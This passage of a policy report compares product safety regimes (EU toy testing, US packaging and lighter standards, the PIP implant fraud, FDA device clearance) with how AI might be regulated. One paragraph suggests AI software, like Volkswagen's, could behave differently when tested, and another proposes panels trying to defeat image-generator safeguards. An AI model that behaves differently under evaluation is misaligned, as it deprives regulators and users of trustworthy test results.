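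The numerical limits cannot cover every hazard, so the broad requirement still applies. Article 48 lets the Commission remove a toy that meets all the particular requirements but still presents a risk, if national authorities disagree about what to do and no other procedure can deal with it. Article 82 of the AI Act has a similar purpose, but it would have to handle many ordinary cases, whereas the toy provision is a fallback for unusual ones.

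### How often self-declared goods fail

A CE mark on a toy usually means that the maker has declared it safe, but authorities regularly find marked toys that are unsafe. In the EU's joint testing projects, national authorities choose product categories, buy samples in their own countries and send them to accredited laboratories. The European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report* covers 656 products in seven categories, from high chairs to electric heaters. Authorities mostly chose samples based on risk, and the Commission cautions that the results do not represent the European market. Slime toys were included because so many had failed in 2019.

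The Commission's factsheets *Electric toys*, *Chemicals in toys* and *Toys from non-EU webshops* describe earlier joint tests. The Austrian consumer health office, BAVG, has published the results of a joint test of swings, climbing frames and similar toys. AGES's *Carnival costumes* (2026) reports a national campaign. Toy Industries of Europe, the toy makers' trade association, describes its own test in *TIE Shopping Exercise 2025 report* (2025).

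| Goods | Selection of samples | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Electric toys (EU, 2021) | Category chosen by authorities | 25% in the laboratory; 52% on warnings and instructions |
| Plastic toys, tested for chemicals (EU, 2022) | Online and physical shops | 37% (35 of 94) |
| Toys from sellers outside the EU (EU, 2021) | Deliberate focus on a suspect source | 80% for older children, 88% for under-threes |
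| Swings, climbing frames and similar toys (EU) | 62 of 89 bought online | 83% |
| Baby soothers (EU, 2024) | Mostly by risk | 25% in the laboratory |
| High chairs (EU, 2024) | Mostly by risk; 39 from shops, 21 online | 40% in the laboratory; 83% with warnings and labels |
| Carnival costumes (Austria, 2026) | Targeted campaign | 25% on any ground; 10% for safety defects |
| Unbranded toys from online marketplaces (industry, 2025) | First pages of search results, plus lookalikes of toys already known to be unsafe | 96%; 86% had serious safety issues |

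Failure rates depend heavily on where testers buy the products. In the test of swings and climbing frames, only 5 of the 62 toys bought online passed, compared with 10 of the 27 from physical shops, according to EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules*. The industry test covered only unbranded or unfamiliar toys from third-party sellers, and the association warns that they do not represent all toys on those platforms. Its members also compete with those sellers. But products from ordinary shops often fail too. Hungary's consumer authority reported in *62% of the toys tested failed customs inspections* that 42 of 66 types of toy from commercial outlets had failed, and most of the high chairs in the 2024 project came from physical shops. In the United Kingdom, which has kept similar rules, 80% of the 583 products in OPSS's *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* for 2024–25 were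 non-compliant.

These figures show that a maker's declaration is weak evidence, particularly from an unknown online seller. They can't be used to estimate how many toys in Europe are unsafe, because nobody has tested a random sample of the whole market. Some failures are minor, since a missing label is less dangerous than a chair that tips over. More high chairs failed only on warnings, markings and instructions than failed laboratory tests.

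The European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026) reports that Safety Gate, the system European authorities use to warn each other about dangerous non-food products, carried a record 4,671 alerts in 2025, up 13% on the year before. The journalist Mazzantini (2026) reported that this was double the 2022 figure, that toys made up 16% of the alerts and that chemicals were the main threat in over half. The total is a poor measure of safety because more alerts can mean more dangerous goods or more inspectors. It is better evidence of how much authorities do once they find something. In the 2024 joint project, they ordered 64 recalls from consumers and 76 sales bans, and imposed 28 sanctions on sellers.

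An outsider can find these failures without the maker's cooperation. The toy association bought 70 toys and sent them to a laboratory, and a consumer group or a parent could do the same. The technical file matters less when anyone can test the toy directly, for example by checking whether a bear's eye pulls off.

A compulsory outside check would catch some bad toys before sale. The United States requires independent laboratories to test children's products, but this testing also needs supervision. Since July 2026, importers there have had to file key data electronically, including where a laboratory tested the product. The US Government Accountability Office found that the safety regulator had no plan to ensure the data were accurate and on time.

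### Do measurable limits prevent injuries?

A limit that is easy to check may still do little good. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument for this doubt in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), where he argued that people who feel safer take more risks, which offsets some or all of the benefit. The best evidence on this comes from American rules on medicine bottles, cigarette lighters and cars.

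Under a 1970 US law, up to 200 children aged about four test the packaging of a medicine by trying to open it. At least 85% must fail in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must still have failed after a demonstration and five more minutes. Adults must be able to open the package. The rule doesn't mention springs, tabs or plastic, so firms can use any design that passes.

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, studied the rule's effects in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996). His regression used yearly deaths of children under five from 1964 to 1992 and accounted for the long-term decline in accidental deaths and changes in how many drugs people took. The packaging was associated with a death rate up to 45% lower than expected without it, or about 24 fewer deaths a year. The main weakness is the lack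 of a comparison group. The rule applied to the whole country at once, so the estimate depends on how well the regression predicts what would have happened without it. Another weakness is that Rodgers worked for the agency that enforces the rule.

W. Kip Viscusi had been less optimistic in *The Lulling Effect* (1984), finding no clear drop in aspirin poisonings that he could credit to safety caps and an increase in poisonings from other painkillers. He suggested that caps lulled parents into leaving medicines within reach, and that some people found the caps so annoying that they left the bottles open. His design has the same weakness as Rodgers's, since it infers the effect from a break in a trend. The two also measured different outcomes. Most poisonings are not fatal, and a cap that slows a child down may reduce the dose without preventing the accident. Rodgers later examined aspirin deaths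 in *The Effectiveness of Child-Resistant Packaging for Aspirin* (2002) and estimated a reduction of about a third, so deaths seem to have fallen even though parents may well have become more careless.

The evidence on lighters is stronger because older children serve as a comparison group. Since 1994, US rules have required disposable lighters to resist at least 85% of a panel of young children, who try a dummy lighter that gives a signal instead of a flame. Linda Smith, Michael Greene and Harpreet Singh evaluated the rule in *Study of the Effectiveness of the US Safety Standard for Child Resistant Cigarette Lighters* (2002), using reports from selected fire departments to compare fires that children started with lighters in 1985–87 and 1997–99. Children under five, whom the rule was meant to stop, started 71% of those fires before the rule and 48% after it. Smith and colleagues estimated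 that fires started by under-fives fell 58% relative to those started by older children, and that the rule prevented about 100 deaths in 1998.

Anything that affected children of all ages equally, such as less smoking or more smoke alarms, cannot explain that shift. A change that affected only small children could explain it. The fire departments were also not a random sample. If the new lighters were too hard for some six-year-olds to light as well, the study understates the benefit. All three researchers worked for the agency that wrote the standard, as Rodgers did.

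The largest estimates of lives saved are for cars, but it is also hardest to tell how many of those lives the rules saved. US vehicle standards limit crash-test results, such as the deceleration of a dummy's chest. Makers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some to test and can order recalls. The agency's Charles Kahane estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) that seat belts, airbags, stronger doors and other improvements saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. He calculated how many more people would have died without the technologies, using records of actual fatal crashes and earlier estimates of how much each technology reduces the risk of death.

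The standards account for only part of this total, which also includes lives saved by equipment that makers fitted before any rule required it. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved, and their effect also depends on laws and habits that make people wear them. Many of the underlying estimates compare people who were already in a crash, so they would miss any extra crashes caused by bolder driving.

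Peltzman had those extra crashes in mind. He projected trends from before the standards of the 1960s and concluded that more pedestrian deaths and more accidents overall had offset the fall in deaths among people in cars. Such projections change a lot with the choice of years and variables. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav instead tested the idea in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), using the fact that American states passed belt laws at different times. The laws saved lives, though fewer than the government had claimed, and deaths among people outside the car did not increase significantly. Some offsetting probably happens, but it would have to be enormous to cancel Kahane's total.

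None of these studies compares a measurable limit with a planning duty on the same product, so they cannot show that limits work better than procedures. They do show that a limit can reduce deaths even though firms certify their own products and people respond to the safer product in unhelpful ways.

### Liability when a product still causes harm

If a toy bear's eye comes off and a child chokes on it, the family can claim compensation from the producer. EU law has made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* updates those rules for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. It expressly counts software as a product, so it covers AI systems, but it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

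The family must prove that the bear was defective, that the child suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If the family shows that the bear breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes the defect, and the maker must disprove it. A laboratory result showing that the eye comes off too easily would be strong evidence of such a breach. The court also presumes a defect if the maker refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence.

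Breaking safety rules hurts a maker's defence against liability more than following them helps it. A court considers safety requirements when it decides whether a toy bear was as safe as people are entitled to expect, but a bear that passed every test can still be defective. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. In most countries, the maker is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

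The same rules will apply to many AI systems. If a software fault makes a care robot drop a patient, the patient can sue the robot's maker and the developer of the defective software. Proving a defect in a complex model is hard, so a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a breach of its accuracy or risk management rules could also trigger the presumption for physical injuries. This supports Selbst's argument for keeping records, because the developer's documents can decide whether an injured person is compensated.

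However, the Directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for things people use only for work. Under its recitals, discrimination, breaches of privacy and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The women whom the ranking tool turned away lost the chance of a job, which the Directive does not cover, and a person whom a credit model wrongly refuses a loan has not suffered covered damage either. They must rely on equality, data protection or contract law, and usually have to prove their case without the Directive's presumptions.

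### Which AI harms have an agreed test?

The EN 71 limits work because choking and lead poisoning are physical harms with well-understood causes, and because simple tests can approximate a child's body, with a cylinder for the throat and an acid bath for the stomach. A few AI harms are similar, but many of the uses in Annex III involve different kinds of harm.

| Harm | What a tester could measure | Is there an agreed limit? |
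|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking fails to stop for a pedestrian | Speed at which the car hits a dummy on a test track | Yes, in vehicle approval rules |
| Face recognition confuses two people | Share of pairs of different people that the software treats as the same person | No general limit, though the measure is well established |
| A hiring tool favours men | Ratio of selection rates among real applicants | None in the AI Act |
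| A hiring tool rejects a capable applicant | Nothing direct, since she never does the job | No |
| A chatbot makes a lonely child dependent on it | Questionnaires, hours of use, experiments over months | No |

The face recognition and hiring cases in the middle of the table mainly need a regulator to decide how much harm to tolerate in total and how much of that to allow from one source, as in the lead calculation. The decision is easier for lead because nobody benefits from lead in a toy bear's eyes, whereas raising one group's selection rate lowers another's. For the capable applicant and the lonely child, regulators would need research before they could set any meaningful figure.

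A good measure is also less useful for AI if nobody outside the firm can take it. Toy bears of the same model release about the same amount of lead wherever they are sold, so an authority can buy one and test it. The ranking tool's impact ratio changes with the applicants, so an authority that buys a copy of the tool also needs the supermarket's applicant records.

Software can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars met US emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and turned the pollution controls up. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. Any numerical limit for AI would need to be checked in ordinary use as well as before sale.

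The child-resistant packaging test, which uses a panel of four-year-olds, is probably the most useful precedent for harms that depend on what users do. A regulator could give 200 testers ten minutes each to make an image generator produce a forbidden picture, and limit the share who may succeed. The regulator would not need to understand how the safeguards work, just as the packaging test does not depend on how a cap works. The weakness of this approach is that, unlike small children, people who defeat an AI system's safeguards often publish their methods. The test would have to be repeated, with testers who know the latest methods, for as long as the product is on sale.

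A talking toy can cause both physical and psychological harm. If the maker of a teddy bear adds a chatbot, the new toy regulation leaves the AI's hazards to the AI Act, except that the maker must take children's vulnerability into account in its safety assessment. A recital adds that the assessment should cover mental health risks where appropriate. The bear may not be high-risk under the AI Act, because a chatbot that only tells stories may not count as a safety component. The bear's eyes must still withstand a force of 90 newtons, but there is no numerical limit on how attached a child may become to the voice. If the child suffers a medically recognised psychological injury, the family could sue under the new liability rules, but it would have to persuade a court what level of safety a talking bear should offer.

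## Breast implants and European device certification

Most toy makers in the EU may certify their own products, but the maker of a breast implant needs a certificate from an outside certifier, called a notified body. The outside check matters more for implants than for toys because a patient cannot examine the gel inside her body. For more than a decade, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland made this check at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French firm that filled most of its silicone implants with a gel it had never declared.

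### What the certifier examined

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991 near Toulon. To sell implants across Europe, the firm needed a CE mark under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, and it chose the quality assurance route. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system, meaning its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting products. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, class III, in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine a design dossier describing the materials and the tests on them. It then had to return periodically to check that PIP was following its procedures.

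The dossier named a medical gel from the supplier NuSil. According to *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), by the French health ministry (DGS) and the device regulator of the time, Afssaps, PIP instead mixed its own gel. At least 90% of it was silicone oil from distributors of industrial chemicals, with a little of a product meant for the electronics industry. Nobody had written the recipe down, and the gel varied widely from batch to batch.

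TÜV Rheinland audited PIP 13 times between October 1996 and January 2010. Every audit after the first, which was preliminary, ended in approval. The last finished on 27 January 2010, seven weeks before French inspectors discovered the fraud. In its statement *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that PIP gave its auditors extensive documents about the declared gel and hid all evidence of the undeclared one. It also says that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants.

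### How the fraud came to light

Afssaps had inspected PIP in June 2001, soon after letting it sell silicone implants in France. The inspectors found a batch in which PIP had mixed the two components of the NuSil gel at 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP withdrew the batch and blamed a weighing error, and Afssaps closed the case. The agency also asked PIP to send five implants for testing, and reported in 2003 that they contained only the approved gel. French judges later dated the start of the fraud to late 2002, so those samples may have been typical. Mas, however, told investigators that he had always used his own gel in the two main types. If so, PIP could still have passed the test easily, because it picked the samples itself.

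Afssaps did not return for almost nine years. In 2009, it had the equivalent of five full-time inspectors for medical devices and several thousand firms to watch. No single body had all the warnings. The US regulator had reprimanded PIP over its manufacturing practices in 2000, and 28 people in England had filed complaints in 2006, but the French authorities knew of neither. Afssaps did not receive TÜV Rheinland's audit reports, and TÜV Rheinland says it did not receive the surgeons' rupture reports that went to Afssaps.

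Those reports were also incomplete. By the end of 2009, doctors had reported 78 ruptured PIP implants to Afssaps. After the scandal broke, they reported another 85 ruptures from the same years.

In October 2009, a surgeon wrote to Afssaps about 13 destroyed PIP implants. He had emailed a year earlier and received no reply. In November, an expert adviser forwarded photographs of containers of raw material that had not come from NuSil. Afssaps questioned PIP, noticed that the company's documents did not match, and sent an inspector and a device specialist in March 2010. It gave PIP five days' notice because it did not yet suspect fraud. According to *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012), the inspectors noticed six discarded containers of industrial silicone outside the factory. They established the fraud on the second day. Afssaps banned the implants on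 29 March, and a court put PIP into liquidation the next day.

PIP had sold silicone implants in 71 countries. More than 400,000 women are thought to have received them, according to Medical Xpress' *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants* (2013). Le Quotidien du Médecin put the number in France at about 30,000, of whom more than 18,000 had them removed. ANSM (2013), the successor to Afssaps, reported that the implants that failed did so after 6.3 years on average, compared with a usual life of more than ten. French cancer experts found no evidence that PIP implants caused more cancer than other brands. Many women were harmed by having a second operation or by worrying for years about whether they needed one.

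### Schmitt and the duty to be alert

PIP had no money left, so many of the women and several distributors sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. According to the record before the German courts, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected business records or had the implants examined during them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court whether the directive had required more.

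The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The directive said only that they "may" visit without notice. But once there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps needed to find out whether it does. The court reasoned that a notified body must suspend or withdraw a certificate when a maker no longer meets the requirements, and could not do so if it were free to ignore evidence of a problem.

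The judges also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients. But national law determines whether a patient can claim compensation for a certifier's negligence.

The ruling requires certifiers to act on warning signs but not to look for them. This gives them an incentive to look less, because they are then responsible for fewer signs. Reed and colleagues saw the same problem in firms that monitor their own AI systems.

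### German and French courts

The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower court had found no warning signs that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland. In a 2020 case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that German device law protects patients and that a negligent certifier can therefore owe damages. It sent that case back to the appeal court to examine the facts.

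In France, a commercial court in Toulon held the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and its French sister company liable in 2013, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared both in 2015, but France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018. In February 2021, the Aix Cour d'appel (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable, and the Paris court also held it liable in May.

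The French judges had different facts before them from the German judges, and found that the auditors had looked at PIP's purchase orders for raw materials. From 2002, PIP bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none. The highest court, the Cour de cassation (2023), ruled that this shortfall was a sign of the kind described in Schmitt, as were the serious and recurring faults that auditors had recorded in sterilisation and complaint handling. A certifier that has such signs before it must check the devices or the purchase records, or visit without notice.

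The court upheld the finding of negligence but quashed part of the Paris judgment because it made the certifier liable only from September 2006, although the Paris judges' own findings showed a shortage of gel years earlier. In a second ruling the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) found the opposite mistake in an Aix judgment, which had blamed the certifier for sales since April 2001, before the fraud began. It sent the cases to the Lyon appeal court. Two more rulings in 2024, which Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes, confirmed that a certifier can be liable if it should have made an inspection that could have exposed the defect.

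The criminal courts, meanwhile, treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud. The two positions are compatible, since a firm can be both deceived and careless.

Eleven years after the inspection, the Paris court ordered advance payments of only €3,000 to many of the women. The court could compensate them for anxiety as well as physical injury, which matters because most of the people affected have implants that may never rupture.

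### Who pays the certifier?

A manufacturer can choose any notified body in the EU and pays its fees, which gives the certifier a financial reason to be lenient. The patients who depend on the certifier's work have no say in the choice.

The French findings show how this incentive can affect an audit. Employees of TÜV Rheinland France carried out or joined the audits. That company had done business with PIP since 1997, managed PIP's dealings with the German certifier and set the certifier's fee. Its auditors played down the faults they found and recommended keeping the certificate, and the judges described the two firms as increasingly close. Nobody has shown that the auditors knew about the gel, but the incentive could have made even honest auditors less inclined to ask why PIP was buying so little silicone when it had a full order book.

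### Were devices approved first in Europe less safe?

One scandal cannot show whether the European system let through more bad devices than others. In a 2016 *BMJ* study, Thomas Hwang and colleagues compared safety alerts and recalls for 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that had received a CE mark, some approved first in the EU and others first in the United States, where a public agency approves such devices and often demands more clinical evidence. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reported that by January 2016, authorities or makers had issued a safety alert or recall for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%), compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%).

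After adjustment for time, device type, approval route and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The two groups of devices differ in ways that weaken the comparison. All 77 devices approved first in the United States had also gained approval in Europe, whereas 103 of those approved first in the EU had not gained US approval. Firms may take their riskier designs to the market that is easier to enter, and adjusting for company size or device type would not remove that difference. Alerts and recalls also measure how often someone detects a problem and acts on it, not how many patients are harmed.

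Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found a similar pattern in a much smaller sample. They studied 27 devices for ten kinds of heart and blood-vessel treatment. The devices reached the European market three to seven years before the American one, and only 7 had US approval. European patients therefore got both useful and bad devices earlier. Neither study can separate the effect of private certifiers from that of weaker evidence requirements, because the EU had both.

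### What the 2017 regulation changed

The European Commission first responded to the scandal by recommending that notified bodies make unannounced audits, saying there was no established practice for them. The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) then turned several options in the old directive into duties. Notified bodies must now audit makers at least once a year, and at least once every five years they must arrive without notice and test a sample of the products. For class III devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of key materials match the number of finished devices. A lead auditor should not normally stay with the same maker for more than three years in a row.

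The regulation also requires more clinical evidence. Makers of implants and class III devices must generally run their own clinical studies. To rely on a competitor's data by arguing that the two products are equivalent, they now need a contract that gives them full access to the competitor's technical documentation. For the riskiest implants, an independent panel of experts can review the notified body's assessment of the evidence, but makers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

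These duties require auditors, and there were too few. The EU had delayed the start of the regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. Certificates under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024, which could have removed thousands of devices from hospitals. In 2023, the EU extended them, on conditions, to the end of 2027 for most higher-risk devices and to the end of 2028 for the rest. A device that a notified body approved under the directives in force in PIP's time can therefore still be on sale.

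In December 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, routine audits could be less frequent, and notified bodies would make unannounced audits only when they had a specific reason. The last change would bring the law close to the position in Schmitt, under which a certifier must make unannounced visits only if it has seen a warning sign. The stricter duties remain law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text.

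### AI in medical devices

Software that looks for tumours in mammograms is a medical device, and most software that helps doctors diagnose patients needs assessment by a notified body. The AI Act therefore classifies such software as high-risk when it uses AI for that purpose. From August 2028, the notified body will also have to check the device against the AI Act's requirements, in the same procedure. The provider of the hypothetical ranking tool, by contrast, may assess it alone.

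The Commission's 2025 proposal would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's annex where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission would instead have to take those requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under device law. The proposal would also put some software in a lower risk class, where makers can certify more of it themselves. Supporters can argue that the device regulation already requires clinical evidence and risk management, so a second set of rules adds mostly paperwork. But requirements written for AI, such as checking training data for bias, would then depend on rules that the Commission has yet to write.

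Sampling works differently for AI devices than for implants. Every copy of a program is the same, so an auditor learns no more from testing five copies than from testing one. But the results vary with where the program is used, as with the ranking tool. The equivalent of cutting open an implant would be for the auditor, not the maker, to choose recent scans from a particular hospital and run a mammogram program on them.

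### What an audit of a management system can find

The audits at PIP found faults, including poor sterilisation and a complaints database that the auditors could not check. Such audits can detect a disorganised firm or one with no procedure for a known danger, but they are much less likely to catch a firm that keeps good records of something it is not doing. Several other checks could have exposed the gel.

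| Check | What it would probably have shown at PIP | Duty of the notified body in PIP's time | Duty since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read procedures and batch records | Approved gel throughout | Yes | Yes |
| Compare gel purchases with implants made | A shortage from 2002, and no purchases in 2004 | Only after warning signs | Yes for class III, where appropriate |
| Visit without notice | Containers and orders of industrial gel | Only after warning signs | At least every five years |
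| Analyse implants that the auditor picks | The wrong gel | Only after warning signs | During unannounced audits |

French officials at DGS/Afssaps doubted that an unannounced visit would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. The Paris judges had no doubt that it would have, at least from September 2006, because PIP hid its industrial silicone only during audits and would not have had time to move the containers. The judges' view is more convincing, since inspectors found the fraud in 2010 even after giving five days' notice. But those inspectors also had photographs, a pattern of implant ruptures and a reason to distrust the paperwork, so surprise may matter less than knowing what to look for.

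The purchase orders were the easiest evidence to check. A firm that fills 10,000 implants with 300 grams of gel each needs three tonnes of gel, and an auditor with an invoice and a production figure can do that calculation in a minute. Both documents came from PIP. Comparing them would have revealed the shortage, which checking whether each was in order did not reveal.

PIP also had to lie about its gel, because using any gel other than the one specified in its dossier was a breach. The provider of the ranking tool has no such reason to lie about its impact ratio, because the AI Act sets no minimum. Better audits would catch a provider that falsified its ratio, but they would not make a low ratio unlawful if the provider recorded it honestly.

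## How the United States clears and approves medical devices

PIP picked its own certifier and paid the fees. A firm that wants to sell a silicone breast implant in the United States must instead get approval from a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only about one in a hundred of the new devices that the FDA lets onto the market gets the full review that an implant gets. For nearly all the others, the FDA asks whether the device is as safe as one already on sale, and that older device may never have been properly tested. The American system still has a reputation for strictness, which fits the finding by Hwang and colleagues that devices approved first in Europe had more alerts and recalls.

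### Three classes and two routes to market

Congress created the present system with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court traced the law to a series of failed devices, above all the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women used in the early 1970s. A congressional report linked it to 16 deaths.

The law sorts devices by risk. A device belongs in class III if it supports life and health or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury, and if lighter controls cannot give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

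| Class | Examples | What the maker must do | Who sets the limit on harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Elastic bandages, examination gloves | Follow general controls: register, label honestly, run a quality system, report serious incidents | Nobody, for the particular device |
| II, moderate risk | Powered wheelchairs, infusion pumps | The same, plus any special controls such as performance standards; usually show "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device | Mostly the earlier device |
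| III, high risk | Pacemakers, replacement heart valves | Obtain premarket approval, normally with clinical trials | The FDA, device by device |

Premarket approval requires the maker to submit every study of the device that it knows or should know about, a full description of the components and manufacturing process, and the proposed label. According to the figure the Supreme Court used, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. The agency weighs probable benefit against probable harm, so it can approve a dangerous device if the alternatives are worse. Under a special procedure, it once allowed a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those using it survived. After approval, the maker needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

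Like the AI Act's requirement that residual risk be "acceptable", this test sets no numerical limit. But a public agency applies it to each device before sale, and the approved specification then binds the maker much as a numerical limit would.

Most class II devices take the other route, called 510(k) clearance after the section of the law that describes it. The maker names an earlier device, the predicate, and argues that the new one is substantially equivalent in purpose, technology and tested performance. Laboratory tests are often enough. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and approved 32. The practical case for clearance is that full reviews of the cleared devices, at 1,200 hours each, would have taken 3.8 million hours, or nearly 1,900 people working full time for a year. Clearance also lets firms make small improvements without repeating a clinical trial. And a predicate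 that doctors have used for years provides some evidence, if somebody has tracked how the patients fared.

### How a chain of comparisons can drift

The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so small differences can add up. Suppose reviewers cannot detect a failure rate up to 10% higher than the predicate's. After seven comparisons, the failure rate could be 1.1^7, or about 1.95, times the original, even though no reviewer saw a device that looked worse than its predicate. Many new devices are better than their predicates, but a limit defined relative to the previous product can shift with each new one, unlike a fixed limit such as the one on lead in toys.

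The best-documented chain of clearances ended in the ASR XL, a DePuy hip replacement with a metal ball in a metal cup. Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, which normally requires premarket approval, but the 1976 law let device types already on the market keep using 510(k) until the FDA issued a rule requiring approval. Congress told the agency in 1990 to set a schedule for finishing this work, but 19 types of class III device were still using the easier 510(k) route in December 2012.

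Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip implant*, used FDA documents to trace the ASR XL back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The ancestors included 52 different cup components and 15 heads and sleeves. Makers may claim equivalence to components of earlier devices, so the combination a surgeon implants can be new even if every component has a predecessor.

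The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. In September, Australia's national joint registry reported that an unusually high share of patients with the device needed another operation. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the device needed a second operation within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled it worldwide. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that a device can serve as a predicate even after its maker voluntarily recalls it, unless the FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has found it in violation of the law.

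With pelvic mesh, the part of the body changed. Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh, was already on sale before 1976, at a time when makers did not have to prove that a device was safe. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, the ProteGen sling reached the market with Mersilene as its predicate, although nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. Makers of later pelvic meshes then used ProteGen as a predicate. Surgeons adopted the new products quickly, before full trial results were available.

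Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, mapped the ancestry of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. They found 400 earlier devices, 97% of them descended from six meshes sold before 1976. Mersilene alone had 183 descendants. The typical new mesh had 33 ancestors across an average of seven generations. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public files contained no clinical data for any of the eleven.

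Of the 74 new meshes whose predicates were public, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that makers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. Those three had been on sale for three to five years before the recalls, long enough for other firms to cite them. Zargar and Carr did not measure whether the descendants harmed anyone, and later makers may have removed the flaws. But a firm must name only its immediate predicates, so a reviewer who reads one application may not learn that an earlier mesh was flawed.

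The FDA had cleared mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina by comparing it with older products. In 2016, it moved the mesh into class III, which required makers to prove safety and effectiveness directly. In 2019, it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling the mesh because they had not done so.

### What the recall studies found

Researchers have used recalls to test whether clearance lets more bad devices through than approval does. In a recall, the maker corrects or removes a device that breaks the FDA's rules. The FDA numbers recalls in the opposite order from devices, so a class I recall is the most severe kind, for a device that could well cause serious harm or death.

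Cleared devices account for most recalls but also for most devices, and older studies mostly concluded from the recalls alone that they were more dangerous. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by following every device that entered the market between 2008 and 2017 until the end of 2019. Makers recalled 3,012 of the 28,246 cleared devices (10.7%) and 84 of the 310 approved ones (27.1%). For the most serious recalls, the shares were 0.8% and 5.2%. After adjusting for time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the rate of first recalls that cleared devices had (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.4).

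The FDA sends devices through premarket approval because they are dangerous, so comparing approved devices with cleared ones largely means comparing higher-risk devices, such as pacemakers, with lower-risk ones, such as powered wheelchairs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that approval makes devices worse. It would be more useful to compare similar devices that took different routes, but the data contain few such pairs. The FDA also watches approved devices more closely, often by requiring further studies after sale, which uncovers more faults.

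The FDA's filing system adds to the gap. When a maker changes an approved device, the agency records the change as a supplement under the original number. When a maker significantly changes a cleared device, the device gets a new number and counts as a new product. Recalls caused by later changes are therefore grouped under the original approval for approved devices but spread across several entries for cleared ones. For example, the fault in Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire for implanted defibrillators, came from a change filed as a supplement, so the recall appears under the original approval.

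A trial before sale does not necessarily settle whether a device is safe and effective. Dubin and colleagues cite an earlier review of heart devices, which found that only 27% of the studies behind approvals were randomised.

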